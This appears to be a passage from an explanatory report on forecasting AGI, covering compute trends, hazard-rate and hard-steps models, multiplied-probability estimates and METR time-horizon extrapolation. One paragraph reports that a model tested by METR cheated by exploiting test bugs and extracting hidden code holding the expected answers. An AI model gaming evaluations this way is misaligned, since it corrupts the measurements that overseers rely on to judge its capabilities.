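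Chip supply is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for the latest year is 2.6-fold. But shipments of Google's own AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

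The leading labs' spending has not slowed in the same way. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It also reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

Labs' computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they started at 25% and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, which fits the 80,000 Hours window. If all three grew only threefold a year, they would reach that limit in about 2035.

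Money may become a constraint sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate. 80,000 Hours replies that revenue could pay for much more. It puts annual revenue from frontier AI at around $100 billion, which it says has more than tripled each year for over four years. With trillions of dollars at stake, companies could also pay two or three times as much for electricity and finance many more chip factories.

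Training runs also face a limit on their length. About a third of the growth in their computing power since 2018 came from running them for longer, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, training runs for the largest models will reach that length around 2027. If longer runs supply a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers compensated with more chips.

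These figures support the prediction that growth will slow around the end of the decade, but they don't show that the peak has passed. A fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth in chip sales halves the rate at which factors of ten accumulate. The labs have so far largely avoided the effects of this slowdown by taking a larger share of the supply.

### Progress without larger training runs

The largest-run clock also misses much progress because it counts only new records. A better model from a smaller run, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, adds no trials. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, and that keeping to this pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5 instead used less computation than its predecessor.

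In December 2026, Anthropic released data on its models with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A LessWrong discussion of the release, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Nesov lowered his estimates of the computation behind several Claude models in response. He also suggested that new training methods had made computation about three times as effective in 2026, so a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁶.

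A forecaster can account for algorithmic progress by counting effective computation, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. 80,000 Hours estimates that physical computation for training has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or twelvefold in total. If physical growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective computation would still grow 4.5-fold a year. The yearly odds of AGI would then fall by about 40%, compared with 70% if the forecaster counted only physical computation.

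But algorithms probably won't keep improving at the same rate if growth in computing power slows, because researchers need computing power for experiments and each discovery tends to make the next one harder. If efficiency gains also slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the odds would fall by about two thirds, nearly as much as on the physical clock.

Total research computation would be a better way to count trials than either, and data on it are starting to appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. These estimates cover only recent years, so a forecaster would still have to guess how many trials failed before then.

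AI systems that do research could prevent the decline by replacing scarce human researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. On the research-effort clock, this would count as growth in staff, which could continue after the supply of human researchers ran out. It would still depend on chips, because automated researchers need computing power to run and to test their ideas. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much over the year as raw computing power. The number of automated researchers could therefore grow considerably faster than the supply of chips, at least while such gains last.

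## Letting the chance of success rise as the field matures

Counting research effort or computing power makes the yearly chance of AGI rise when the field speeds up. A forecaster can instead assume that the hazard rate follows a particular curve over calendar time, such as one that rises as the field matures or falls as researchers run out of easy ideas. The forecast then depends on the curve, and often even more on which other beliefs the forecaster holds fixed when changing the curve.

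### A curve from reliability engineering

A common choice is a power law, in which the hazard rate and the cumulative hazard are

$$h(t) = \lambda k t^{k-1}, \qquad H(t) = \lambda t^k.$$

Here t is the number of years since the start, λ sets the overall level, and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises linearly from zero if k = 2, and grows with the square of time if k = 3. If k is below 1, the hazard falls over time.

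Engineers developed this model to describe machines under test. In 1964 Duane plotted total failures of aircraft accessories against total hours of testing and found roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) recounts. Crow turned this pattern into a probability model in 1974, and it became the US military's standard way to track whether a new system was getting more reliable. NIST's *NHPP power law* simulates a machine with an exponent of 0.4, where the first nine failures come within 3,427 units of test time and the next four take another 11,626. Engineers want an exponent below 1 because it means failures are becoming less frequent. In AGI forecasting the event is a success, so an improving field has an exponent, k, above 1.

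Statisticians often call this curve a Weibull hazard, after the distribution that describes the waiting time for a single event. The National Research Council warns that the Weibull distribution isn't relevant to reliability growth, where engineers repair the system and failures recur. The Weibull is the right distribution for AGI because its first arrival is a single event.

### Seventy failures under a rising hazard

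Suppose the forecaster knows k but not λ. With one virtual success and no other prior, every value of λ starts out equally likely, as in the continuous version of Laplace's rule. For a given λ, the probability of no arrival by year T is exp(−λTᵏ). Adding this up over all values of λ gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T^k}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{T^k}.$$

Dividing the result for year T + t by the result for year T gives the probability of t more years without an arrival:

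$$P(\text{no arrival}) = \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^k.$$

This is the change-of-clock formula with time measured as tᵏ. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next ten is 12.5% for k = 1, 23% for k = 2 and 33% for k = 3. AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2096 for k = 1, by 2055 for k = 2 and by 2045 for k = 3.

The forecaster's hazard today is k/T, or 1.4%, 2.9% and 4.3% a year for k = 1, 2 and 3. It falls with each year that passes without AGI, even when the underlying hazard is rising, because the forecaster's estimate of λ after T years of failure is 1/Tᵏ, which shrinks faster than the factor kTᵏ⁻¹ grows. A larger k raises the forecast, but each year without AGI still delays the even-odds date, by 1.4 years with k = 2 compared with two years under a constant hazard.

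Most of the increase from 12.5% to 33% comes from improvement that has already happened. A rising hazard means that the early failures occurred when success was very unlikely, so they are weak evidence about today's chances. In NIST's model, the machine's failure rate stays at its last level when testing ends and engineers stop making changes. If AI research likewise stopped improving today and the underlying hazard stayed level, the probability of no arrival would be T/(T + kt). The ten-year chance of AGI would then be 22% with k = 2 and 30% with k = 3, only slightly less than with continued improvement.

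The power law poorly describes a field that is changing quickly now. With k = 3, the hazard in year 70 is 4,900 times the hazard in year 1, but by then it is growing by only about 3% a year. Research effort that grows by 11% a year increases about 1,500-fold over 70 years and is still growing by 11% a year at the end. Someone who thinks AI research changed most in the last decade should use a different curve, because no moderate value of k concentrates the rise in the hazard in that decade.

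### Why the same curve can lower the forecast

So far the forecaster has had no view about how long AGI should take. Suppose that in 1956 they gave it an even chance of arriving within b years. To include this, let the prior on λ be an exponential distribution with mean 1/bᵏ. The probability of no arrival by year t, judged at the start, is then

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty b^k e^{-\lambda b^k} e^{-\lambda t^k}\,d\lambda = \frac{b^k}{b^k+t^k},$$

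which equals one half at t = b for every k. After T years of failure, the probability of t more is

$$P(\text{no arrival}) = \frac{b^k+T^k}{b^k+(T+t)^k}.$$

A rising hazard raises the ten-year forecast from 5.6% to 9.1% or 11.2% if the median wait is 100 years, but lowers it from 2.6% to 1.6% or 0.6% if the median wait is 300 years.

With the median fixed, half the probability falls before year b whatever the value of k. A larger k shifts that half later, towards year b. The years from 70 to 80 therefore gain probability if b is 100, because they are close to the median, but lose it if b is 300, because they are early. Increasing k from 1 to 2 raises the forecast for this ten-year period if the median wait is below about 181 years and lowers it if the median is longer.

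Forecasters can hold other beliefs fixed instead, such as the chance of success in the first year or the first century.

| What the forecaster holds fixed | AGI in the next ten years, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view of the wait | 12.5% | 23% | 33% |
| A 1/300 chance in the first year | 2.6% | 22% | 33% |
| A median wait of 100 years | 5.6% | 9.1% | 11.2% |
| A 25% chance in the first 100 years | 2.6% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
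| A median wait of 300 years | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Three of the rows start from almost the same forecast and then diverge. With k = 1, a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, a 25% chance in the first century and a median wait of about 300 years are nearly equivalent, so a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them. If the hazard rises, they lead to different forecasts, and the forecaster has to decide which one they believe.

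The second row keeps Davidson's starting probability of 1/300 and adds improvement over time. With k = 2, a forecaster in 1956 would have expected AGI by about 1973 and given seventy years of failure only a 6% chance. Few people who accept 1/300 would accept that forecast. They chose 1/300 because it gives a sensible total probability over many decades, so they should keep that total rather than the starting probability.

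If the starting estimate of the median wait is 300 years, a rising hazard makes AGI by 2036 less likely but brings the date by which it has an even chance of arriving more than a century nearer. That date is 2396 for k = 1 (a constant hazard), 2272 for k = 2 and 2259 for k = 3. Under a constant hazard, seventy failures raise the estimated median wait, counted from the start of the search, from 300 years to 440. With k = 2 they raise it only to 316, because the forecaster expected almost no chance of success in the early years.

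Uncertainty about λ also keeps the forecast reasonable if AGI takes a very long time. With k = 2, a median wait of 100 years and a known λ, the annual chance of AGI would reach about 7% after 500 years of failure. Davidson rejects such distributions because centuries of failure shouldn't make someone increasingly confident of success. When λ is uncertain, the forecaster's hazard peaks at 1% a year in 2056 and falls to 0.4% by year 500.

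### Several tasks that researchers must all complete

A power law describes a rising hazard without explaining it. The hazard might rise because AGI has several parts and researchers must complete all of them, which makes early success unlikely. Davidson's conjunctive model treats the parts as independent and gives each its own semi-informative prior. The parts might be abilities, such as vision and planning, or jobs, such as driving and teaching, and researchers can work on them in any order.

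If AGI requires only one part, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives it about a 25% chance in the first century. If it requires two, the same total requires each part to have a 50% chance within the century, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/100 for each. The chance of completing both in the first year is then about 1 in 10,000. In the early years, the chance that both are complete grows with the square of time, as in a power law with k = 2.

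Davidson calculates the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 for several first-trial probabilities. In each column, the first-century total stays at the level that the first-trial probability gives with one part:

| Number of parts | 1/50 | 1/300 | 1/1000 | 1/3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

For the ten years from the end of 2026, the same method gives a chance of 2.6% with one part, 3.4% with two and 4.5% with 100. The forecast rises because adding parts lowers the probability of success in the first few decades, and the total is fixed, so the probability in later decades must be higher.

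In this model, a project with 100 parts is more likely to succeed soon than a project with one, because the chance of completing the whole within a century is kept at 25%. Each of the 100 parts must then be very easy, with about a 42% chance of completion in its first year. Someone who thinks that AGI has many difficult parts should lower the chance of success in the first century before using the model. Davidson says he had already allowed for this when he chose 1/300.

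The result can also reverse if the forecaster fixes the chance of success over a longer period. Suppose they start from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, keep the chance for the first 500 years at the resulting 33%, and divide AGI into 100 parts. The chance for the next ten years then falls from 0.9% to about 0.08%. Davidson thinks it is reasonable to give this view some weight but unreasonable to be confident in it, because it almost rules out success within a century.

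All these forecasts assume only that at least one part is incomplete. A forecaster who knows how many parts remain can get a very different answer. Davidson gives an example in which each part has Laplace's even odds of being completed in its first year and researchers have worked on all of them since 1956. With one part left at the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. With two left it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. The total number of parts doesn't affect these figures, so with three left the chance is 0.8% whether AGI requires three parts or 1,000.

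That last case shows how strong the independence assumption is. Most people who had seen researchers complete 997 parts would expect the last three to be fairly easy too, but in the model the earlier successes don't change the chance of completing the rest. Davidson calls the assumption fairly unrealistic, though he notes that a conjunctive model is still better than a single-part one if the assumption roughly holds for just two of the parts.

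### Steps that have to come in order

Davidson also ran simulations in which researchers must complete the parts one after another, completing at most one per trial. This sequential model keeps the chance of success low for longer and raises the later chances by more. With ten steps and the same total chance of AGI over the first century, its yearly chance overtakes the one-part model's after about 50 years.

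Biologists and physicists have used a similar model for the evolution of intelligent life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked why humans evolved so late in the period when the Earth could support them. He supposed that evolution had to pass through a series of "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than the time available. If two such steps have rates λ₁ and λ₂, the chance of completing both within T years is approximately

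$$\int_0^T \lambda_1\lambda_2(T-s)\,ds = \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2T^2}{2}.$$

If the first step happens around time s, T − s years remain for the second. While success remains unlikely, the chance of completing n steps within T years is proportional to Tⁿ, so the hazard follows a power law with k = n.

According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Carter initially thought there had been only one or two hard steps, because three or more would usually finish very near the end of the Sun's stable lifetime, and the Sun still has a long time left. He later considered a higher number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed Davidson's report, uses a shorter deadline in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), written with Martin and colleagues. They take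 the Earth's habitable period to be about 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion left for complex life. If all n steps finish in time, the average time left over is the whole period divided by n + 1, so 1.1 billion years left implies about four steps. The same calculation with the 0.4 billion years before life appeared gives about twelve. They choose six as a middle estimate.

The same mathematics has better support in medicine, where researchers introduced it in 1953 to explain cancer. A cell becomes cancerous only after several mutations, each of which would usually take far longer than a lifetime to occur. Hanson and colleagues report that human cancers typically need six or seven mutations and that the ages at which people develop cancer follow the predicted power law. Medical researchers can check this because each body has about 30 trillion cells and many people get cancer, whereas AI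 researchers have a single project and no completed example to count the steps from.

In the hard-steps model, if researchers complete every hard step by a deadline, each step will have taken the same time on average, regardless of its difficulty. This is because a step that would normally take a thousand years and one that would take a million both have to fit into the same short period. If AGI arrived in 2040 after a series of evenly spaced breakthroughs, the spacing wouldn't show that the breakthroughs had been equally hard.

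If the steps are easier than this, the hazard stops following a power law. Suppose AGI needs three steps in order, each with a known hazard of 2% a year (an average wait of 50 years). The overall hazard is about 0.03% a year after ten years and 0.6% after seventy. It can never exceed 2%, because at least one step remains until AGI arrives. The chance of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026 is 6.0% on average, but it varies widely with the number of steps remaining.

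| Steps completed by the end of 2026 | Probability, given no AGI so far | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.1% |
| One | 41% | 1.8% |
| Two | 29% | 18% |

Knowing how many steps have been completed would help a forecaster far more than knowing only that AGI hasn't arrived. Past failure provides a little evidence of that number, but much better evidence comes from what AI systems can do.

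### Multiplying ten probabilities

Some forecasters estimate the probability of each remaining step directly and multiply the results. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on the chance of AGI by 2043, with judges whose estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. In their entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued for 0.4%. They counted only AI that could do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour and that companies had deployed at scale. This definition is stricter than Davidson's because it includes physical work and the factories needed to produce enough chips and robots.

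Their ten estimates each assume that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
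| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and those of the other five to 38%. The lowest estimate, for running costs, is based on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100 times in fifteen years. If computation per dollar kept growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would improve about 400 times over that period, which is still much less than the gap. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether AI needs as much computation as they attribute to the brain.

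Critics objected that the steps are correlated. Better algorithms, for example, would reduce the computation needed, make robots easier to control and give investors a reason to build more chip factories. Multiplying the estimates is still correct if each one fully accounts for success in the earlier steps, so the dispute is about whether these estimates do.

Multiplying the chances each step has at the outset can greatly understate the chance that all the steps succeed. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or hard, in which case each has a 30% chance. Before any step is attempted, each has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The actual chance that all ten succeed is 17%, nearly all of it from the easy case. Each success makes the easy case more likely, so the chance of the next step succeeding should rise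 from 60% for the first step to 75% for the second and almost 90% for the last.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they made this adjustment. Their 46% for chips and power is substantially higher than what they would give without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded, and they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because they expect AGI to provoke both. They also acknowledge that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". For the product to reach at least 10%, the ten estimates would need a geometric mean of about 79%, compared with 58% for theirs.

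A second objection, which is harder to answer by adjusting the numbers, is that some of the steps can substitute for one another. If algorithms turn out to be very efficient, for instance, the world may not need a massive expansion of chip production. Requiring every step to reach its own threshold therefore counts some successful futures as failures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they averaged over a wide range of computing needs when they estimated chip production, which answers the objection for that step. But their list also has separate entries for wars and regulation because they could delay AGI, and none for events that could speed it up, such as a government race to build it, which tends to bias the overall estimate downwards.

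Having more parts to AGI raises the forecast in Davidson's conjunctive model but lowers it in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method. Davidson fixes the chance of achieving the whole and lets the parts become easier as their number grows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate each part separately, so every added step reduces the overall probability. If the forecaster knows about particular obstacles, their method makes better use of that knowledge, but a small error repeated across ten estimates has a large effect. Raising each of their estimates by a fifth of its value, up to a maximum of 100%, would raise the answer from 0.4% to about 1.9%.

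### When research gets harder

The hazard could also fall, because researchers usually try the most promising ideas first. Reliability engineers see a similar pattern. The National Research Council explains that early tests bring the largest improvements because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. After engineers fix those, each remaining fault takes more testing to find. If some routes to AGI are also more promising than others, each failure leaves a worse set to try.

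Economists describe the resulting decline as a fall in research productivity, the percentage improvement in technology per researcher-year. In Charles Jones's model, research productivity is proportional to A^(φ−1), where A is the level of technology, so it falls as technology improves if φ is below 1, as Davidson assumes. Davidson's sources include work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who argue that ideas are getting harder to find.

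The decline is steep if the number of researchers stays constant, because year t adds a fraction 1/t to all previous effort. With φ = 0.5, technology improves by about 20% a year after ten years of research and by 2.9% a year after seventy. If each 1% improvement has the same chance of producing AGI, as Davidson assumes, the underlying hazard also falls in proportion to 1/t.

More researchers can offset this only if the field grows very fast. If the number of researchers rises with the square of time, total effort rises with its cube, and the hazard is three times as high as with a constant workforce but still falls in proportion to 1/t. Exponential growth only keeps the hazard constant. Under Davidson's assumptions, the hazard keeps rising only if the growth rate of research effort keeps rising too, so a larger workforce and better tools are not enough to justify k = 2 or k = 3. Someone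 who prefers those values has to reject one of the assumptions, for example by arguing that AGI needs several steps and that a 1% improvement is more likely to produce it once most of them are complete.

In the power-law model too, a falling hazard gives a lower near-term forecast than a constant hazard. With k = ½, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 6.5% for a forecaster with no view of how long the wait will be, 3.0% for one with a median wait of 100 years and 2.2% for one with a median of 300. For the forecaster with a median of 300 years, a rising hazard also gives less than the constant hazard's 2.6%, because it puts most of the probability centuries ahead. A falling hazard lowers the forecast because it puts much of the probability in the first decades, which have already passed without AGI, and leaves a long tail of very late arrivals.

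Growth in the number of researchers may be evidence against a falling hazard rate. Davidson points out that people join a field partly because it is making good progress, and that none of his models takes this into account. The same growth could come from investors' enthusiasm or from commercial success in uses that have little to do with AGI. To tell these causes apart, a forecaster would have to look at what the extra researchers have achieved.

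## Forecasting from measured gains in AI capability

A forecaster can find out what the extra researchers have achieved by measuring what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. Succession rules leave out these measurements, so they contain no information about how close the goal is.

The four-minute mile shows how much measured progress can improve a forecast. By 1945, official world records for the mile went back 32 years, and nobody had run it in under four minutes. If each year counts as a failure, Laplace's rule gives an even chance of success by 1978. But the record had fallen from 4:14.4 to 4:01.4, or about 0.4 seconds a year, and at that rate it would fall below four minutes in about 1949. Roger Bannister ran 3:59.4 in 1954, five years after the trend date and 24 years before the Laplace date.

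A forecast that extends a measured trend until it reaches the level taken to be the milestone is called a threshold-crossing model.

### From a trend to a hazard rate

Many measures of technology grow by a roughly constant percentage each year, so it helps to count progress in doublings. Let x(t) be the number of doublings between now and time t, and suppose it grows by μ a year on average. If the milestone is exactly b doublings away and growth is perfectly steady, it arrives after b/μ years. The hazard rate is zero until that date, when arrival is certain.

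Real progress is uneven, so the next step is to add random variation:

$$x(t) = \mu t + \sigma W(t).$$

W(t) is a random walk, which moves up or down by chance, and σ is its typical size after one year. The typical size grows with the square root of time, so it is 2σ after four years.

The forecaster also doesn't know where the threshold is. Suppose their best guess is m doublings from now, with a standard deviation of s doublings and a bell-shaped distribution. The probability that the milestone has arrived by time t is then approximately

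$$P(\text{arrival by } t) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu t - m}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2 t}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The numerator is how far the trend has passed the best guess, and the denominator combines the two sources of uncertainty. (The approximation ignores cases where ability crosses the threshold and then slips back, which are rare if the trend is steep.)

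The hazard starts near zero when the threshold is probably far away, and climbs as the trend approaches it. It keeps climbing if the forecaster is confident about the growth rate, because the trend soon passes every plausible threshold. But it can later fall if the forecaster thinks that growth may be slow or that the measure may leave out something essential, because a long wait without AGI makes those possibilities more likely.

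### How far ahead technology trends can be extended

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of trend on 53 technologies whose costs tend to fall exponentially. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, in which part of each year's random change carries over into the next. They then made forecasts using only the data before earlier dates and compared them with the actual costs. The model predicted the size of the errors well, and after rescaling, errors for different technologies and forecast lengths followed the same distribution.

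Ignoring the carry-over between years, we can derive how fast the errors grow. Random variation over the next τ years has a variance of σ²τ. The drift is also uncertain, because an average of m past yearly changes has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies that error by τ. The total variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

In a forecast based on seven years of data, random variation contributes more to the error than uncertainty about the growth rate for the first seven years, and less after that. The accuracy of a forecast that extends a short record over several decades therefore depends mostly on whether the estimated growth rate is right.

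Forecasting from a variable other than calendar time may not help much. Under *Wright's law*, costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time alone and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

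These results support extending trends, but they concern costs, where anyone can choose a threshold in advance. For AGI, a forecaster also has to choose a measure of ability and decide what level counts as AGI.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It calls the measure a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how researchers calculate it:

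1. They collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically.
2. They pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They estimate the rest.
3. They run the AI system six times on each task.
4. They fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and find where it crosses 50%.

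An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than a person. Its success rate varies among tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according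 to Faisal, which is about tenfold growth a year. METR (2026) estimated slower growth in January, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019 and 131 days since 2023.

Earlier in 2026, models became too capable for the test to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the test's tasks were that long, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. The November update added much longer tasks.

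Cheating adds to the uncertainty in measured time horizons. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

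The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress, so it matters little to a forecast of several years.

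However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may come from models passing through that easy range. Progress from GPT-5's two hours to a working week can't be sped up in the same way, because difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length over that range.

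### Hazard over a task and hazard over the years

Toby Ord's hazard rates for AI agents, which come from the same data, describe an agent's chance of failing as a task goes on, whereas the hazard rate in an AGI forecast describes the chance of achieving AGI as the years pass. A hazard rate that falls during a task therefore doesn't imply that AGI is becoming less likely each year.

Ord discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the power-law hazard with exponent k to each model's results. The exponent was about 0.6 for AI systems of all generations and about 0.37 for humans. A mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce exponents below 1. Newer models improved because their hazard was lower at every point in a task. With k = 0.6, doubling the horizon requires cutting the hazard by about a third, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the hazard falls by about a third in that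 time.

The two hazards are connected because the arrival of AGI may depend on reliability as well as task length. If an AI system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and k is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about six hours and its 99% horizon is about two minutes. METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the horizons at very high reliability. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires 99% reliability therefore starts from a much less certain estimate than one who uses the 50% horizon.

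### A worked example

Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026. A forecaster's best guess is that AGI will arrive when the horizon reaches ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which is nearly nine doublings away. The forecaster thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the threshold lies between one and a hundred working years. Suppose also that random variation in the horizon has a standard deviation of one doubling after one year.

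The table gives the chance that AGI arrives in each year, if it hasn't arrived before. The first two columns use doubling times of 3.6 months and 196 days. The third weights them equally, but adds a 30% chance that AGI needs abilities these tasks don't test, so that no time horizon would be enough.

| Year | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days | Either rate, with a 30% chance that no horizon is enough |
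|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 22% | 5% | 9% |
| 2029 | 47% | 12% | 18% |
| 2030 | 67% | 20% | 21% |
| 2031 | 79% | 28% | 18% |
| 2032 | 86% | 36% | 14% |
| 2033 | 90% | 43% | 11% |
| 2034 | 93% | 48% | 8% |
| 2035 | 95% | 53% | 5% |
| 2036 | 96% | 57% | 3% |

The chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% in September 2029 with the faster trend and in October 2031 with the slower one. In the third column, the hazard peaks in 2030 and then falls, because each further year without AGI makes it more likely that the horizon was the wrong thing to measure. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 69%, compared with 12.3% under Laplace's rule and 2.6% with Davidson's starting probability of 1/300.

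These figures come from assumptions chosen to show how the method works. The threshold matters less than its vagueness suggests, at least while growth is fast. If AGI needs a horizon ten times as long, the halfway date is 12 months later with the faster trend and 21 months later with the slower one. The 30% matters more, since without it the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be about 99%.

Recent results favour the faster trend. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The November figure of about a working week is close to 40 hours, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

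### When AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a steady trend would underestimate the pace of progress if AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Better systems would speed up research, which would produce still better systems sooner. In a threshold-crossing model, this feedback makes each doubling take less time than the one before.

Small changes to the doubling time compound. In the worked example, the horizon reaches ten working years in 32 months if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon gets there in 22 months and passes every finite threshold within three years. If each takes 10% longer, perhaps because new ideas become harder to find, it gets there in 49 months.

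The most detailed evidence on this feedback comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

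METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. That score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

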